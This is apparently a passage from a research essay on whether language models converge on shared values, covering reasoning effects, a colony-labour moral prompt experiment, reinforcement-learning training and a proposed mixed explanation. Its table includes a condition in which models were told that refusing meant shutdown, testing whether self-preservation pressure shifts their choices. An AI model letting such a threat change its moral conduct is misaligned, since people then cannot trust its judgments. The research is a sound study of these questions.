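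Reasoning seems to make models more alike. Parikh compared 25 models with their reasoning switched on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned. An answer given after reasoning was typically about 1.5 times as probable among other models' answers as one given without it. Shared structure predicts this, but so does shared bias if companies teach their models to reason in similar ways. A better test would be to let talkie and its twin reason about questions on which they initially disagree. If they moved towards each other, a common default couldn't be the reason.

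An independent researcher tried to show that capable models reason their way to the same values. He told five models that they ran mining operations on a distant colony, home to an invented intelligent species called the Veth, and asked them to decide whether to use the Veth as unpaid labour. He presented this as a business case, said there would be no legal consequences, and told the models to reason from first principles without appealing to any existing consensus. He counted a reply as converged if it rejected the plan for the Veth's own sake.

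| Model | Converged (of 20) | Converged when told that refusing meant shutdown (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 (refused every time) | 0 (refused every time) |

The researcher sees a tentative link with capability but calls the results inconclusive. If the true rates were equal, a gap as large as the one between 10 and 16 would still appear about one time in ten. The model he ranked as most capable gave no usable answers, and he classified the replies by himself.

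A larger experiment of this kind would have a deeper problem, because an instruction changes the text a model responds to but not the weights that determine the response. Those weights still contain everything the model learned about enslaving intelligent beings from abolitionists, philosophers and science fiction, as well as what it learned from whatever its developers rewarded. The invented name hides little, since the prompt describes creatures that form social bonds, solve problems and avoid harm. A model told to ignore consensus will probably write like people reasoning independently, who in modern text usually reject slavery.

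Simpler tasks show the same limit. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the models replaced one common answer with another. Durian made up 44 per cent of the answers, and the top three fruits made up 84 per cent. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that a modern model didn't write in a consistent period style even when shown examples of period prose.

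The researcher suggests repeating his test with a base model, which would remove the influence of post-training but not of the corpus. Testing whether reasoning alone leads models to reject the plan would require a model whose training text took slavery for granted. Talkie doesn't qualify, because people had been publishing arguments against slavery for well over a century before 1931.

Strong optimisation could expose differences that ordinary questions miss, as it did for image classifiers that mistook altered apples for toasters. Researchers could have a program rewrite a description of an outcome until one model rates it as highly as possible, then have a second model rate it. If both models have learned the same value, the second should also rate the result highly. If they match only on familiar cases, the second model's rating should fall behind the first's as the search continues.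 This test would cost little with open models. People would also have to judge the highest-rated descriptions, because a shared flaw could make both models overrate them.

### Training by reinforcement on tasks

Developers increasingly reward models for solving problems in mathematics, programming and office work, where a program can often check the result. Shared structure predicts that values learned from human text will persist through this training unless the tasks reward something else. Under shared bias, values should depend on the tasks, and models should keep similar values only if companies choose similar tasks.

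The available evidence is indirect. In the larger OLMo 3.1 model, the share of answers matching the most common one fell only from 58 to 57 per cent during reinforcement learning, but that stage was short by the standards of leading companies. Two DeepSeek models show a bigger change. V3.2 descends from the same base as the earlier V3-0324, but had further training and a new reinforcement learning method. The two models' most frequent answers differ in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. However, reinforcement learning is only one of the differences, and the answers are again words, not moral choices.

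A direct test would be to train several copies of one open base model on different kinds of task, such as proofs, sales negotiations and cooperative games, without using example answers, and to measure each copy's values at intervals. If the copies kept the same values, they might have inherited them from their shared training data, so the experiment would need a second base model trained on separate data. If their values diverged, a defender of shared structure could reply that the explanation concerns what models learn from human data, and that rewards from a game aren't human data. That reply is consistent with the explanation as defined, but it would make the explanation less useful for predicting the values of future models.

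### What a mixed explanation predicts

A single explanation need not cover every value. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, an essay on LessWrong, tested the preferences of 22 models from five companies about possible changes to themselves. All the models rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive or hostile, but their other preferences differed by company. Preferences correlated strongly with alignment in Anthropic's models (0.62 to 0.72) but not in xAI's Grok 4.1 (0.037). The essay concludes that companies have to aim for alignment because models don't become aligned on their own. The agreement on harmful changes could come from human writing or from safety training that every company does.

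Four models would be enough to start separating these sources. Researchers would train base models on two separate corpora and put each through two separately designed kinds of post-training. If $v_{ij}$ is how strongly the model with corpus $i$ and post-training $j$ favours something, a simple mixed explanation is

$$v_{ij} = h + c_i + p_j$$

where $h$ is common to all four models, $c_i$ comes from the corpus and $p_j$ from post-training. Suppose the two models trained on web text approve of something at 70 and 60 on a scale of 100, and the two trained on old print at 30 and 20. Changing the corpus then moves approval by 40 points, and changing the post-training moves it by 10.

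Each value should have its own pattern. These are guesses based on the evidence so far:

| Value | Probable source | Models that should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Saving lives matters more than receiving money | Human writing in general | All four |
| Marriage between people of different races is acceptable | Corpus | Those with the same corpus |
| An assistant shouldn't take sides on immigration | Post-training | Those with the same post-training |
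| Cruelty is worse than disloyalty | Human writing for the order, post-training for the size of the gap | All four on the order, but only those with the same post-training on the gap |

The last row shows why researchers should record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. The sum may also be too simple, because post-training might exaggerate whatever lean a base model already has. The same post-training would then push two models with opposite leans in opposite directions, so its effect couldn't be added as a fixed amount.

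A mixed explanation can fit almost any result if its defenders decide afterwards where each value came from, so they should assign each value a source before seeing the results. With ten values and three possible sources for each, random guessing would get seven or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.
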